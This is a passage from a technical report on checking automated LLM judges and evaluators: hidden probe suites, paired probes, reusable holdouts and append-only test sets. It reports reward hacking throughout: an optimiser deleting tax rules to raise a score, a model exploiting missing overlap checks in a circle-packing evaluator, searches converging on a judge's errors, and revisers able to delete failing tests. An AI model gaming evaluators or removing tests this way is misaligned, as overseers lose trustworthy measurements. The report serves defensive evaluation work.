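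The Optimizer can also use the Teacher's feedback to infer what the Teacher will accept. It can revise a rejected draft up to three times, and it retains the Teacher's objections between attempts. A draft that passes on the third attempt may have improved, or it may only match what this Teacher accepts.

The most damaging failure came from a wrong label. Software that converted human reviews into reference results marked a contract as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record. One contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the measured score but made the agent worse at its job. The label was exogenous, because the agent could not alter it, but it was still wrong. PROCTOR's rerun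 of the training cases would not catch such a deletion, because it measures the pass rate against the same label, so someone has to find and correct the label itself.

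## Hidden probe suites: how they are built, scored and weakened by reuse

A hidden probe suite is a set of outputs with known reference results that neither the judged model nor whatever revises the judge can read. The 1,000 patches in the worked example were one such suite.

### Building a suite

The tester first collects outputs, which for a coding agent are patches for many different bugs. Most should come from the agent itself, because a judge's error rate depends on whose work it evaluates, as Iyengar found. The tester should also keep patches that the judge has rejected in ordinary use. With accepted patches alone, the tester can count the wrong ones but can't calculate what share of all wrong patches the judge accepts.

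Next, the tester runs hidden tests on every patch, on a machine the agent cannot reach, and records the results. The tester repeats each run to find tests whose results vary, then drops the patches that depend on those tests.

The suite needs both correct outputs and plausible wrong ones, since almost any judge will reject an empty file. A more useful wrong probe reads well, passes the tests the agent can see and fails only on certain inputs. The agent's own failed attempts are the most realistic source of wrong probes, but they may be scarce or all contain the same fault. The tester can create more by introducing faults into correct patches, as in mutation testing, and running them to confirm that they fail.

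The tester then stores the suite where the agent and the judge's developers cannot read it. The judge has to see the outputs, but it must not see the reference results or be able to tell a probe from ordinary work. If every damaged patch had "broken" in its file name, a judge could get a perfect score by reading file names. A few canary cases can help reveal a leak.

Finally, the tester runs the judge with its usual prompt and settings and counts the wrong patches it accepts and the correct patches it rejects. In the worked example, the judge accepted 60 of 600 wrong patches, or 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 13%. It accepted 360 of 400 correct patches, or 90%, with an interval of about 87% to 93%. If the judge had accepted two of only 20 wrong patches, the estimate would still be 10%, but the interval would be about 3% to 30%.

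### How many probes are enough

A judge that accepts no wrong probes may still accept wrong outputs occasionally. If its true false acceptance rate is f, the chance that it rejects all of n independent wrong probes is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The bound is about 1% for n = 300 and 9.5% for n = 30. Because n counts only the wrong probes, a suite of 1,000 probes with 50 wrong ones has a bound of about 6%.

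Even a 1% false-acceptance rate can be too high if the agent rarely succeeds. If the agent fixes a hard bug on only 1% of its attempts, a judge that accepts 90% of correct patches and 1% of wrong ones will accept more wrong patches than correct ones.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent. Ten wrong patches for the same bug may share one mistake, and a judge that misses it once will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, 300 wrong patches for 30 bugs provide no more information than 30 probes, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Adding new bugs is therefore usually better than adding more wrong patches for the same bugs.

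### How Meta checked the ARE verifier

*ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes a check of this sort on a judge for agents that use a simulated smartphone. Human annotators specified the actions each task requires, such as sending a particular email. The judge, called the ARE Verifier, matches these against the agent's actions. It uses ordinary code to check details that must be exact, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model to check flexible ones, such as the wording of the reply. It also checks the order and timing of the actions.

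The researchers first altered the annotators' solutions in ways they knew would either preserve or break them, and confirmed that the verdicts changed accordingly. These tests are quick, but they cover only the failures someone thought of, and the altered solutions may not resemble anything an agent would do. The researchers therefore also labelled 450 real trajectories (records of an agent's actions) by hand. They compared the verifier with a plain language-model judge, which received the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

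| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Share of accepted trajectories that were correct | Share of correct trajectories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language-model judge | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures imply a false acceptance rate for each judge, though they don't include one. About 140 of the 450 trajectories must have been correct and about 310 wrong. The plain judge accepted roughly 100 of the wrong ones, or a third, which gives it a Youden index of about 0.5. The ARE Verifier accepted one or two. Two errors in 310 would put the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate at about 2%.

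Because both judges used the same model, most of the improvement probably comes from dividing the work and leaving exact comparisons to code. The reference results were human labels rather than execution evidence, and the trajectories came from agents doing the benchmark's tasks, not from agents trained to satisfy the verifier. In separate reinforcement learning experiments, a model did exploit the verifier, and the researchers added a check on whether the agent's messages made sense.

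### Paired probes

A judge can reach the right verdict without using the evidence. If it accepts a good patch that comes with a log of passing tests, it may have relied on the log or only on the code. To find out, the tester gives it the same patch with a log in which an important test fails. The two versions form a paired probe, and the verdict should change from accept to reject.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used this method on agents that answer biology questions by analysing data files. They made three kinds of edit to each dataset:

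- A null edit, such as shuffling the order of the cells, leaves the supported answer unchanged.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence needed to decide, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- A flip makes the data support a different answer.

They call an answer evidence-grounded if it stays the same after a null edit, follows the data after a flip, and after a withdrawal either changes or comes with a statement that the data cannot support it.

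They also prove that a single run on unaltered data cannot show whether an answer is grounded. For any record of an agent's steps and final answer, one can construct two agents that both produce that record on the original data. When the data change, one switches to the newly supported answer and the other repeats the old one. An evaluator that sees only the original run receives the same input for both agents, so it has to give them the same score. The same argument applies to a judge and its verdict. A trace can still make one explanation more likely, for instance by showing that the agent never opened the file.

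On 18 questions about single-cell data, agents running on three Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without any. Only 41% of their runs gave the correct answer and responded properly to both the withdrawal and the flip. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset but still answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left". After a flip, 61% of runs followed the data, while 30% kept the old answer. However, the agents could often do the analysis. Replacing gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the tasks raised the share of runs that followed a flip from 58% to 93%.

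Null edits are an essential control because language models sometimes change their answers for no reason. In this experiment, answers agreed 98% of the time after a null edit, the same rate as when the researchers repeated a run. The researchers checked each edit by recomputing a statistic chosen in advance. They dropped four of 22 candidate questions because the original data did not support the official answer. In an early version, one agent detected an edit from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. After that, the researchers saved every file, including the originals, with the same program.

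Zhang and Li tested judges on the same runs. Nearly nine times in ten, a Claude judge scored runs that followed the flipped data lower than runs that ignored it. But Zhang and Li had given the judge the original answer key, as a benchmark would, so the result mainly shows how a judge scores when it relies on an outdated key. When they asked the judges to grade whether the answer followed the data, runs that followed it scored higher than runs that didn't more than 70% of the time.

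A tester can require the judge to get both versions of a pair right before counting the pair as correct. A judge that ignores the evidence then scores zero, because it gives both versions the same verdict, and random guessing scores at most 25%. Null pairs, in which the evidence stays the same, show whether the verdict changes anyway, as it did with the misleading notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

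### The commit-first study

A hidden suite can also track what happens as a search optimises against a judge. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) used one to test commit-first judging, a proposed defence against gaming. The judge solves the task before it sees the candidate answer, and accepts the candidate only if it matches its own solution. In an earlier experiment that Gozel cites, this method reduced the false acceptance rate to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the judge reasoned step by step with the candidate already in view. Gozel examined 24 relevant judge configurations supplied with eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none used the commit-first method.

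The experiment used four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, for 96 per run. Half of a program's score was the share of visible tests it passed, and the other half came from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two highest-scoring programs seeded the next round. A hidden test suite then checked whether each program was correct, but the search never received its results.

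Gozel defines a program as diverged if it scores at least 0.8 but fails the hidden suite. A program that passes every visible test gets 0.5 from those tests, so it reaches 0.8 if the judge gives it 0.6 or more.

Before the main runs, Gozel tested the hidden suite on 16 deliberately broken programs. It caught 15 and missed one that rearranged the caller's list, because the only relevant check used a list that was already sorted. The test also exposed a gap in the error-handling checks, which Gozel fixed. To look for checks that were too strict, Gozel traced each hidden check back to the task description and found two that tested for behavior the description didn't require. Both had been used in the experiment, but rescoring all 1,642 stored programs showed that neither had changed the number of diverged programs in any run.

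The suite had 13 checks across the four tasks. Gozel calls a check reachable if at least one program known to be wrong fails it but passes every visible test. Twelve checks were reachable. Every program, correct or broken, passed the other one, so it added nothing.

| Task | Judge | Diverged programs out of 96, ordinary judging | Diverged programs out of 96, commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|---|
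| Merging intervals | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | Claude Opus 4.8 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |
| Merging intervals | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 (one run) | 0 (one run) |

On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round, so nothing diverged.

The interval task asks for a program that merges ranges of numbers when they overlap or touch. The winning program also merged ranges with a gap between them, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. No visible test covered this case, and every program in these runs passed all the visible tests, so only the hidden suite revealed the problem. The 90 and 93 do not estimate the judge's general false acceptance rate, because each round built on the previous winners and one mistake could spread to nearly all the programs.

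Commit-first judging removed the problem on this task but made it worse on the duration task, where the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations, and programs that did the same matched it. One of these runs recovered to an average hidden score of 0.958, while the other finished at 0.667, the same score as the judge's solution. Gozel plausibly suggests that the programs had converged on the judge's mistake, but the task had only three hidden checks, so any program that failed just one of them would score 0.667.

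Gozel proposes a quick way to test whether the defence is safe, by having the judge solve each task and running its solutions against the hidden checks. Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts and Opus in one of three. Neither solved the duration task. Gozel argues that these results explain where commit-first judging worked, but the evidence is weaker for Opus on the interval task. A judge that succeeds a third of the time would produce correct solutions in both judging runs only one time in nine, so Opus may have been lucky. Three attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate well, and Gozel recorded the judge's solution in only one of the two runs.

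The study covers four small tasks and one model family. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges, but has published the tests, broken programs and run records, so others can recompute the hidden scores.

### How reuse weakens a suite

Gozel's search never had access to the hidden results. But in practice, a developer often revises a judge, tries it on the suite, sees the result and revises it again. This can gradually fit the judge to the suite, even if nobody reads the probes.

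Suppose the developer learns only whether each revision passed. Each answer then leaks at most one bit, because m answers can form only 2^m sequences of passes and failures. If the developer's response to each sequence is fixed, the process can end in at most 2^m different judges. If the developer makes random choices, the same limit applies once those choices are fixed.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this count into a limit on overfitting. For one judge chosen before anyone uses the suite, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the chance of its measured error rate being too low by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of probes. With 2^m possible judges, the chance that this happens to the final one is at most 2^m × exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk the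 tester is willing to accept, gives

ε = √((m ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For 1,000 wrong probes and δ = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Accept-or-reject answers received (m) | Possible underestimate of the false acceptance rate (ε) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.19 |

A measured false acceptance rate of 10% therefore supports an upper bound of 13.9% if the suite is unused, but 29% after 100 answers. Bringing the bound back to 13.9% would take about 24,000 wrong probes. Most of the increase occurs because each revision can depend on earlier answers. If the developer had fixed 100 judges in advance and tested them all, the upper bound would be 16.2%.

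These are worst-case limits, and the real error may be much smaller, but a simulation by Dwork and colleagues showed that it can be substantial. They generated 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of 10,000 more, which played the role of a hidden suite. Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also did so in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a prediction rule. The rule was over 63% accurate on the holdout set but 50% accurate on new data.

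### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to make reusing hidden test data safer. To check a judge, it would need an open set of probes that the developer can read and a hidden set that only the algorithm can read. After each revision of the judge, the algorithm measures the error rate on both sets. If the two rates are close, it returns the open-set rate, which the developer could already calculate, so the developer learns only that the hidden rate is similar. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden rate with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops returning rates when the budget runs out.

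Every answer given within the budget is guaranteed, with high probability, to be close to the true rate, even if the developer bases each revision on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

With the constants in the proof, 100 questions at a tolerance of 0.05, 95% confidence and a budget of one require about 5.5 million hidden examples, far more than most testers have. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their simulation, which the theorem does not cover. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by no more than about 0.04.

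SparseValidate, a related method by the same researchers, limits how often the rarer of two answers can occur. If 100 revisions produce at most five acceptances, there are about 79 million possible sequences of answers instead of 2^100. With 1,000 wrong probes, this lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.10. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that also returns only yes-or-no answers and is meant for confirming a finding after exploration ends.

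### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions face the same problem, because entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed showing an entrant a new score only when it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise showing the previous best again. The method also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin, so entrants learn nothing from small chance improvements.

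The Ladder algorithm guarantees the accuracy of the best score so far, but not of every submission's score. With k submissions and n test examples, the worst error in that best score grows roughly as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as √(k/n), which increases much faster with k. The guarantee is still weak for a small suite. With 100 submissions and 1,000 examples, no choice of margin brings the proven limit on the error much below 0.33.

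Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder against an attack. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The combined answers were no better than chance on the other 8,000, but their score on an ordinary leaderboard kept improving as the number of submissions grew. The Ladder showed only a small bias. The version tested sets its margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions.

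They then applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the contest website Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the test shows only that the Ladder did no harm.

An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If several agents are revising a judge and can share what they learn, their revisions should all be compared with a single shared previous best.

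### Whether this overfitting happens in practice

Studies of reused public test sets have mostly found less overfitting than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that image-recognition researchers had used for years. All the models did worse on the new images. But overfitting to the old set should have made improvements there bring smaller and smaller improvements on the new one, and this did not happen. The researchers caution that this does not rule out every form of overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about 100 Kaggle competitions that also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

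Results are more mixed when software does the tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm. About 40% of the searches showed some overtuning, meaning that they improved the validation score but worsened real performance.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often act as if they were using the Ladder, because they pay attention only to clear improvements on the previous best. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so testing another one reveals little new. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels.

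Hidden probe suites have less of this protection because most judges choose between only two labels, accept and reject, and many suites contain only a few hundred cases. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, which keeps the bound after 100 accept-or-reject answers to 0.027. An automated reviser can also use every answer it gets, including small changes that a person would ignore. Peng and colleagues found that some agents deliberately look for such information, though the attempts in their audit failed.

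### Comparing the remedies

The leakage bound puts coarser answers, fewer queries and fresh probes on the same scale. The table assumes a stock of 1,000 wrong probes and δ = 0.05. An exact score on 1,000 probes can take 1,001 values, so it can leak almost ten bits.

| How the tester uses the 1,000 wrong probes | Possible underestimate for the final judge |
|---|---|
| 20 revisions, exact score each time | 0.27 |
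| 20 revisions, score rounded to the nearest 10 percentage points | 0.16 |
| 20 revisions, accept or reject | 0.092 |
| 20 revisions, accept or reject, stopping after three acceptances | 0.071 |
| 5 revisions, accept or reject | 0.057 |
| 20 revisions, a fresh batch of 50 probes for each | 0.17 |
| 20 revisions on 500 probes, then one final check on the other 500 | 0.055 |

Coarser answers help a great deal and require no extra computation, but they give the developer little idea of what to fix. Open probes can show what needs fixing, and trying each revision on them first means fewer revisions need testing on the hidden suite.

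Using fresh probes for every revision removes the leakage, but it splits a fixed stock into batches that are too small. With 50 wrong probes per batch, sampling error is larger than the leakage from reusing all 1,000 and reporting only accept or reject. Saving half the stock for one final check works much better, and the developer can use the other half freely, even with exact scores. Kaggle similarly ranks entrants at the end on a private part of the test set.

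The final check has this precision only the first time it is used. If the judge fails and the developer revises it in response, the 500 reserved probes have started to leak too, so the next final check needs new probes. The tester can move the used probes to the open set, where developers can read them and work out what went wrong.

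## Test sets that grow and never shrink

Probes are still useful after developers have read them, because they record mistakes that earlier judges made, and a tester can require every later judge to avoid those mistakes. But if whatever revises the judge can also edit the test set, it can make the judge pass by deleting the cases the judge gets wrong, which is easier than fixing the judge. An append-only test set prevents this because people can add cases, but nobody can silently remove or change one.

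A few deletions can noticeably change a score. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a software project whose tests included 1,870 programs from the LLVM compiler project. During later development with a DeepSeek model, this set shrank to 1,820. On the original set, 1,748 programs (93.5%) had passed, after allowing for a fault in the test runner. If all 50 excluded programs were failures, dropping them would raise the pass rate to 96.0% without any improvement in the software. Some exclusions look reasonable, such as two helper programs, and the project's notes list every exclusion, so readers can question them.

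Coding agents don't seem especially prone to deleting tests in ordinary work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared changes that developers proposed with and without an agent's help. Within the same repository, the agent-supported changes added tests more often and deleted them less often. This is only mildly reassuring, because deleting a test brings a much larger benefit in an automated search that keeps whichever version scores best.

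### What the rule guarantees

Let T₀ be the original test set and T₁, T₂ and so on the sets after each addition. The append-only rule says that each set contains the last:

T₀ ⊆ T₁ ⊆ T₂ ⊆ …

Let P(T) be the set of judges that give the right verdict on every case in T. A judge that gets everything in T₁ right must also get everything in T₀ right, so

P(T₀) ⊇ P(T₁) ⊇ P(T₂) ⊇ …

The judges that pass can only become fewer. Once a case has ruled out a judge, no later addition can let it back in.

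This guarantee holds only if a judge has to get every case right. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and a judge gets 90 of 100 cases right, so it fails. If someone then adds 100 easy cases and the judge gets them all right, its score rises to 190 out of 200 and it passes.

The set also needs correct outputs. If it contains only wrong outputs that earlier judges accepted, a judge that rejects everything will pass. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for model-written checking programs, includes correct cases for this reason. On one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine correct runs because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless query.

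### Regression testing and counterexamples

Programmers have long rerun old tests after changing a program, a practice called regression testing. When they fix a bug, they usually add a test that would fail if the bug came back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes the same for language-model products, with a fixed suite of important cases and past failures that runs whenever the model, prompts or underlying documents change. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes legal experts writing test cases for software that decides who is eligible under a law. The cases are reused when someone rewrites the rules, so they catch any case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

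Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, uses a growing set of inputs to write a program automatically. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), it began as a way to complete a partly written program. A synthesiser proposes a program that works on the inputs collected so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program fails. If the verifier finds one, it adds that input to the set and the synthesiser proposes a new program.

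Suppose the goal is a program that returns the absolute value of x, and the set contains only the input 5. The synthesiser proposes "return x", which works for 5. The verifier finds that it fails on −3 and adds −3 to the set. The next program must handle both inputs, so the synthesiser proposes "return x if x is positive, otherwise return −x". If the set kept only the latest counterexample, the synthesiser could alternate between "return −x", which fails on 5, and "return x", which fails on −3, and never finish.

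In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), each new candidate must be correct on every counterexample found so far (*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, 2016). Each counterexample eliminates at least the program that failed on it, so the search must end if the number of possible programs is finite. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) notes that it then ends with a correct program.

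The CEGIS verifier typically uses a logic solver to check all possible inputs, as *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes, so it can establish that no counterexample remains. A judge's test set can't establish this, because someone testing a judge can run only the outputs available.

### One cycle

Suppose the coding agent fixes a bug in a function that reads dates, and the judge accepts the patch. Hidden tests later run the function on 29 February, and it crashes. The cycle then has four steps:

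1. The tester records the bug report, the patch, the judge's version and verdict, and the log of the failed run.
2. The tester appends the patch to the set as a wrong output. A repaired version of the same patch goes in as a correct one, so that a new judge can't pass by rejecting every patch that deals with dates.
3. A developer or an automated reviser produces a new judge.
4. The tester runs the new judge on the whole set. It replaces the old judge only if it gets the new cases and all the earlier ones right.

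Random variation in a language model's verdicts makes the last step harder. Suppose a judge gets each case right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all 500 cases right is 0.995^500, or about 8%. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each case raises this to about 96%, but uses three times the compute.

This variation can also look like a fault in the work being judged. In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents repeatedly extend web applications and an automated judge reruns earlier tests. Of the previously passed tests, 5.2% no longer passed, but some of these changes came from the judge rather than the application.

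### HASE: an evaluator exploited and repaired twice

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, applied this cycle to evaluators made of ordinary code. Their system, HASE, trains Qwen3-8B, a small language model that can either submit a solution or edit the evaluator that scores its solutions. A second evaluator, which the model cannot edit, supplies reference results at the end of each training phase. If the two evaluators disagree about a solution, HASE adds it to a mismatch set.

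HASE accepts an edit to the evaluator only if the edit fixes more of the recorded mismatches and doesn't break a separate group of cases that already worked. The model's reward for an edit depends on how many mismatches it fixes, so editing an evaluator with no recorded mismatches earns nothing.

One task was to pack circles into a square without overlaps. The original evaluator didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square, and the model exploited this. Its solution scored 35.46 on the editable evaluator and 0 on the fixed one. HASE recorded the mismatch, and the model added both missing checks. The next valid solution scored 2.607.

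The new overlap check still allowed an error of 10⁻⁸, while the task allowed only 10⁻¹². The cases recorded so far hadn't exposed the difference. A later solution relied on the looser limit and again scored 0 on the fixed evaluator, so the model tightened the check. The two evaluators agreed from then on, and the search reached 2.635983, matching the result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system.

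Luo and colleagues caution that agreement on the mismatch set covers only the cases seen so far. After the first repair, the evaluator agreed with the reference on the recorded cases but could still be exploited. The task was also favourable, because each missing check was a short geometric condition. A language-model judge's blind spot may be much harder to identify and fix. HASE's rule is weaker than the one defined above, because it allows edits that leave some mismatches unfixed.

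### VeriEvolve: preserving every earlier verdict

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule for programs that check whether an agent has left files and folders in the required state. For each task, Claude wrote a set of correct, wrong and nearly correct final states and a program to tell them apart. That program then stayed fixed while the system searched for better agent prompts. Iacob and colleagues likewise change their search objective only between stages of the search, for example by adding an adversarial term.

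When a weaker agent's result fooled the checking program, the system compared it with a result from a stronger agent. It turned each relevant difference into a pair of cases, one with the difference and one without. A revised program could replace the old one only if it met four conditions:

- It accepted the stronger agent's result.
- It rejected every result that had fooled an earlier version.
- It kept the same verdict on all earlier cases.
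- It gave the right verdict on the new cases.

One task required the agent to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each empty folder. The first checking program looked for the placeholder in only five of the eight empty folders, and accepted a result from GLM-5.2, the weaker agent, that had no placeholder in the other three. The comparison produced six new cases, and a three-line change added the missing checks. The revised program correctly judged all 11 cases and both agents' results, and GLM-5.2 then completed the task correctly.

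The system repaired all three checking programs known to have accepted wrong work. The rule rejected two of the six attempted revisions. However, GLM-5.2 then solved only one of the three tasks.

Across the 30 file tasks, the original checking programs agreed with the benchmark's verifier on all 141 cases used to build them. This is weak evidence because Claude wrote both the cases and the programs. On 122 distinct states that agents produced later, the programs agreed with the verifier on 113, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected six. During the search, GLM-5.2 went from solving 6 of the 30 tasks to solving 18, and Claude went from 27 to 30. No experiment compared the search with the same number of unguided attempts, so repeated tries may explain part of the gains.

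VeriEvolve still needed outside evidence from the benchmark's verifier to identify the three wrong acceptances. Li and colleagues checked whether disagreement between the two agents could have replaced the verifier. Flagging every disagreement would have caught all three errors, but it would also have flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

### Writing the tests before the feature

Once the search starts, both systems add cases only after an evaluator makes a mistake. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires developers to write the tests for a feature before they build it. Every change must then pass the whole suite, including the tests for earlier features, so a system that modifies itself must meet criteria it did not choose.

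Soni applied this method to his own agent software. The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over six further releases, while its original safety requirements stayed the same. To show that the checks could fail, he also ran them on deliberately broken models of the software. In one model, an action could bypass the required approval, and the checker found a four-step example of this happening.

The final count doesn't by itself show that nobody removed a test, because added tests can offset removed ones. Soni also acknowledges that he graded his own system. The checks that cover every possible state apply only to small models of the software, the largest with 291 states, and not to the learned components.

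### When a recorded label is wrong

An append-only set also keeps its mistakes. If the set labels a correct patch as wrong, a judge can pass that case only by repeating the error. A larger set is more likely to contain such mistakes. If each label has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a set of 300 cases has no wrong labels is about 5%.

Some errors come from the software that runs the tests. In the project with the 1,870 compiler tests, a fault in handling line breaks had marked 190 passing programs as failures. Other errors come from trusting a strong model. Across all of Li and colleagues' environments, the checking programs accepted 36 final results from the stronger agent, but the benchmark's verifier rejected one of them. Without that verifier, the wrong result could have become the reference for later revisions. Li and colleagues did not test how much damage this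 would do.

A wrong label has to be corrected. The one in Wahi's PROCTOR led the optimiser to delete correct tax rules. But if people can edit old entries without leaving a record, they can also change a correct label to match the new judge's mistake. A correction should therefore be a new entry that supersedes the old one and leaves it on record, as in this example.

| Entry | Output | Reference result | Evidence | Supersedes |
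|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Patch A | Wrong | Failed hidden test 12 | None |
| 42 | Patch B | Correct | Passed all hidden tests | None |
| 63 | Patch A | Correct | Test 12 required wording that the bug report did not | 41 |

The tester now scores judges on entries 42 and 63, but anyone can still read entry 41 and see why it no longer counts. The log only grows, but the set of cases in force can change, so a judge that failed because of entry 41 may pass after the correction. The strict rule would not allow this. The person who approves a correction should be independent of whatever revises the judge, because otherwise superseding could be used to remove cases that the judge fails.

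A label can also become outdated, for example when a law changes. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents a series of requests and tests all the requirements that still apply. When a later request changes an earlier one, the benchmark overwrites the old checks. That suits a benchmark whose designers control the tests, but the current test file alone doesn't show what the old checks were.

Some wrong labels are easy to find. VerifierBench forbids opposite labels on cases that give the checking program identical information, because no program could get both right. EvoWeb checked whether a single application could pass all the tests for each request. It found one for 284 of 288 requests, and manual inspection of the other four found no conflicts. The equivalent for a judge's test set is to inspect any case that every available judge gets wrong, because the label may be wrong, though the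 case may just be difficult.

### Why past failures do not measure the current error rate

A collection of past failures is not a random sample of outputs. In the worked example, the judge misjudged 100 of 1,000 patches. It would score 0% on a test set of only those 100 patches, although its accuracy on all 1,000 is 90%.

Suppose a new judge fixes 80 of the 100 mistakes but makes 100 new ones on the other 900 patches. It scores 80% on the set, but its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Requiring a perfect score on the set wouldn't solve this, because a judge that fixed all 100 mistakes could still make new ones elsewhere.

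A collection of past failures shows whether old mistakes have returned. To estimate the judge's current error rate, the tester also needs a random sample of the outputs the judge now receives. The hidden tests must run on every output in this sample, whether the judge accepted it or not.

A growing set also makes scores hard to compare over time. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes four weeks of testing a marketing assistant while its main set of test questions grew from 59 to 133. The success rate tended to fall over 38 runs, although it never dropped below 91.5%. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions, but a decline in the assistant would look the same. Running an early version of the assistant on the final 133 questions would help separate the two explanations.

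### Keeping the cost down

Every case adds to the time it takes to check each new judge. In Maiorano's study, each additional test added about six seconds to a run, and the runs with 133 tests took around 13 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 tests would take almost 17 hours if they ran one after another.

Checks that don't call a language model can be much faster. The optimised test suites that Cheng and colleagues used on revisions of a coding agent took 3.5 seconds per decision. A language-model judge still has to read every case, but the tester can store the reference results instead of running the patches again. Starting with the cases a judge is most likely to fail also saves time, because one reliable failure is enough to reject a judge under the strict rule, although a good judge still has to go through the whole set.

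The tester can also avoid adding near-duplicates. *E-Test* (2025) uses language models to classify the situations that arise in a running program as already covered by existing tests, in need of a test, or likely to cause errors. A filter like this limits the test set's growth without deleting anything, but whatever revises the judge must not control the filter, because refusing to add an awkward case has the same effect as removing it later.

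### Showing that nothing was removed

An outsider may not want to rely on the tester's word that the set has only grown. A hash chain provides a way to check. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, called a hash, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The tester computes each hash in the chain from the previous one and the new entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

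Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the i-th entry and hᵢ is the resulting hash. After entry 100, the tester gives h₁₀₀ to the outsider. If the set later grows to 150 entries, the outsider recomputes the chain for the first 100 and compares the result with the saved hash. Removing, changing or reordering any of those entries would produce a different hash.

The outsider must have received the earlier hash when it was made, because a tester who controls every copy can delete an entry and rebuild the chain. The check also can't protect entries added after the last saved hash. Software can easily overlook missing records at the end of a file. *EnvOS* (2026) reports a trial in which an evaluation pipeline rejected 16 of 19 deliberately corrupted records. One of the three it missed had been cut short.

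For a large set, a Merkle tree makes the check quicker. The tester hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To confirm that an entry is in a set of a million, an outsider needs only about 20 other hashes. A similarly short proof can show that a new tree contains all the old entries in their original order. The tester can publish these hashes without revealing hidden probes by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it.

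Neither method shows that the entries are correct, because a false label also produces a valid hash. Soni's software keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions and can pinpoint an altered record, but a record that was wrong from the start would pass the check. PROCTOR's faulty contract label would also have passed.

A hash chain also can't reveal a case that nobody added. The tester can make such omissions visible by publishing a numbered list of the outputs to test before running any of them. An outsider can then see whether a result is missing and rerun some of the outputs to check the reported results.

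## Deciding whether to accept a new version of the judge

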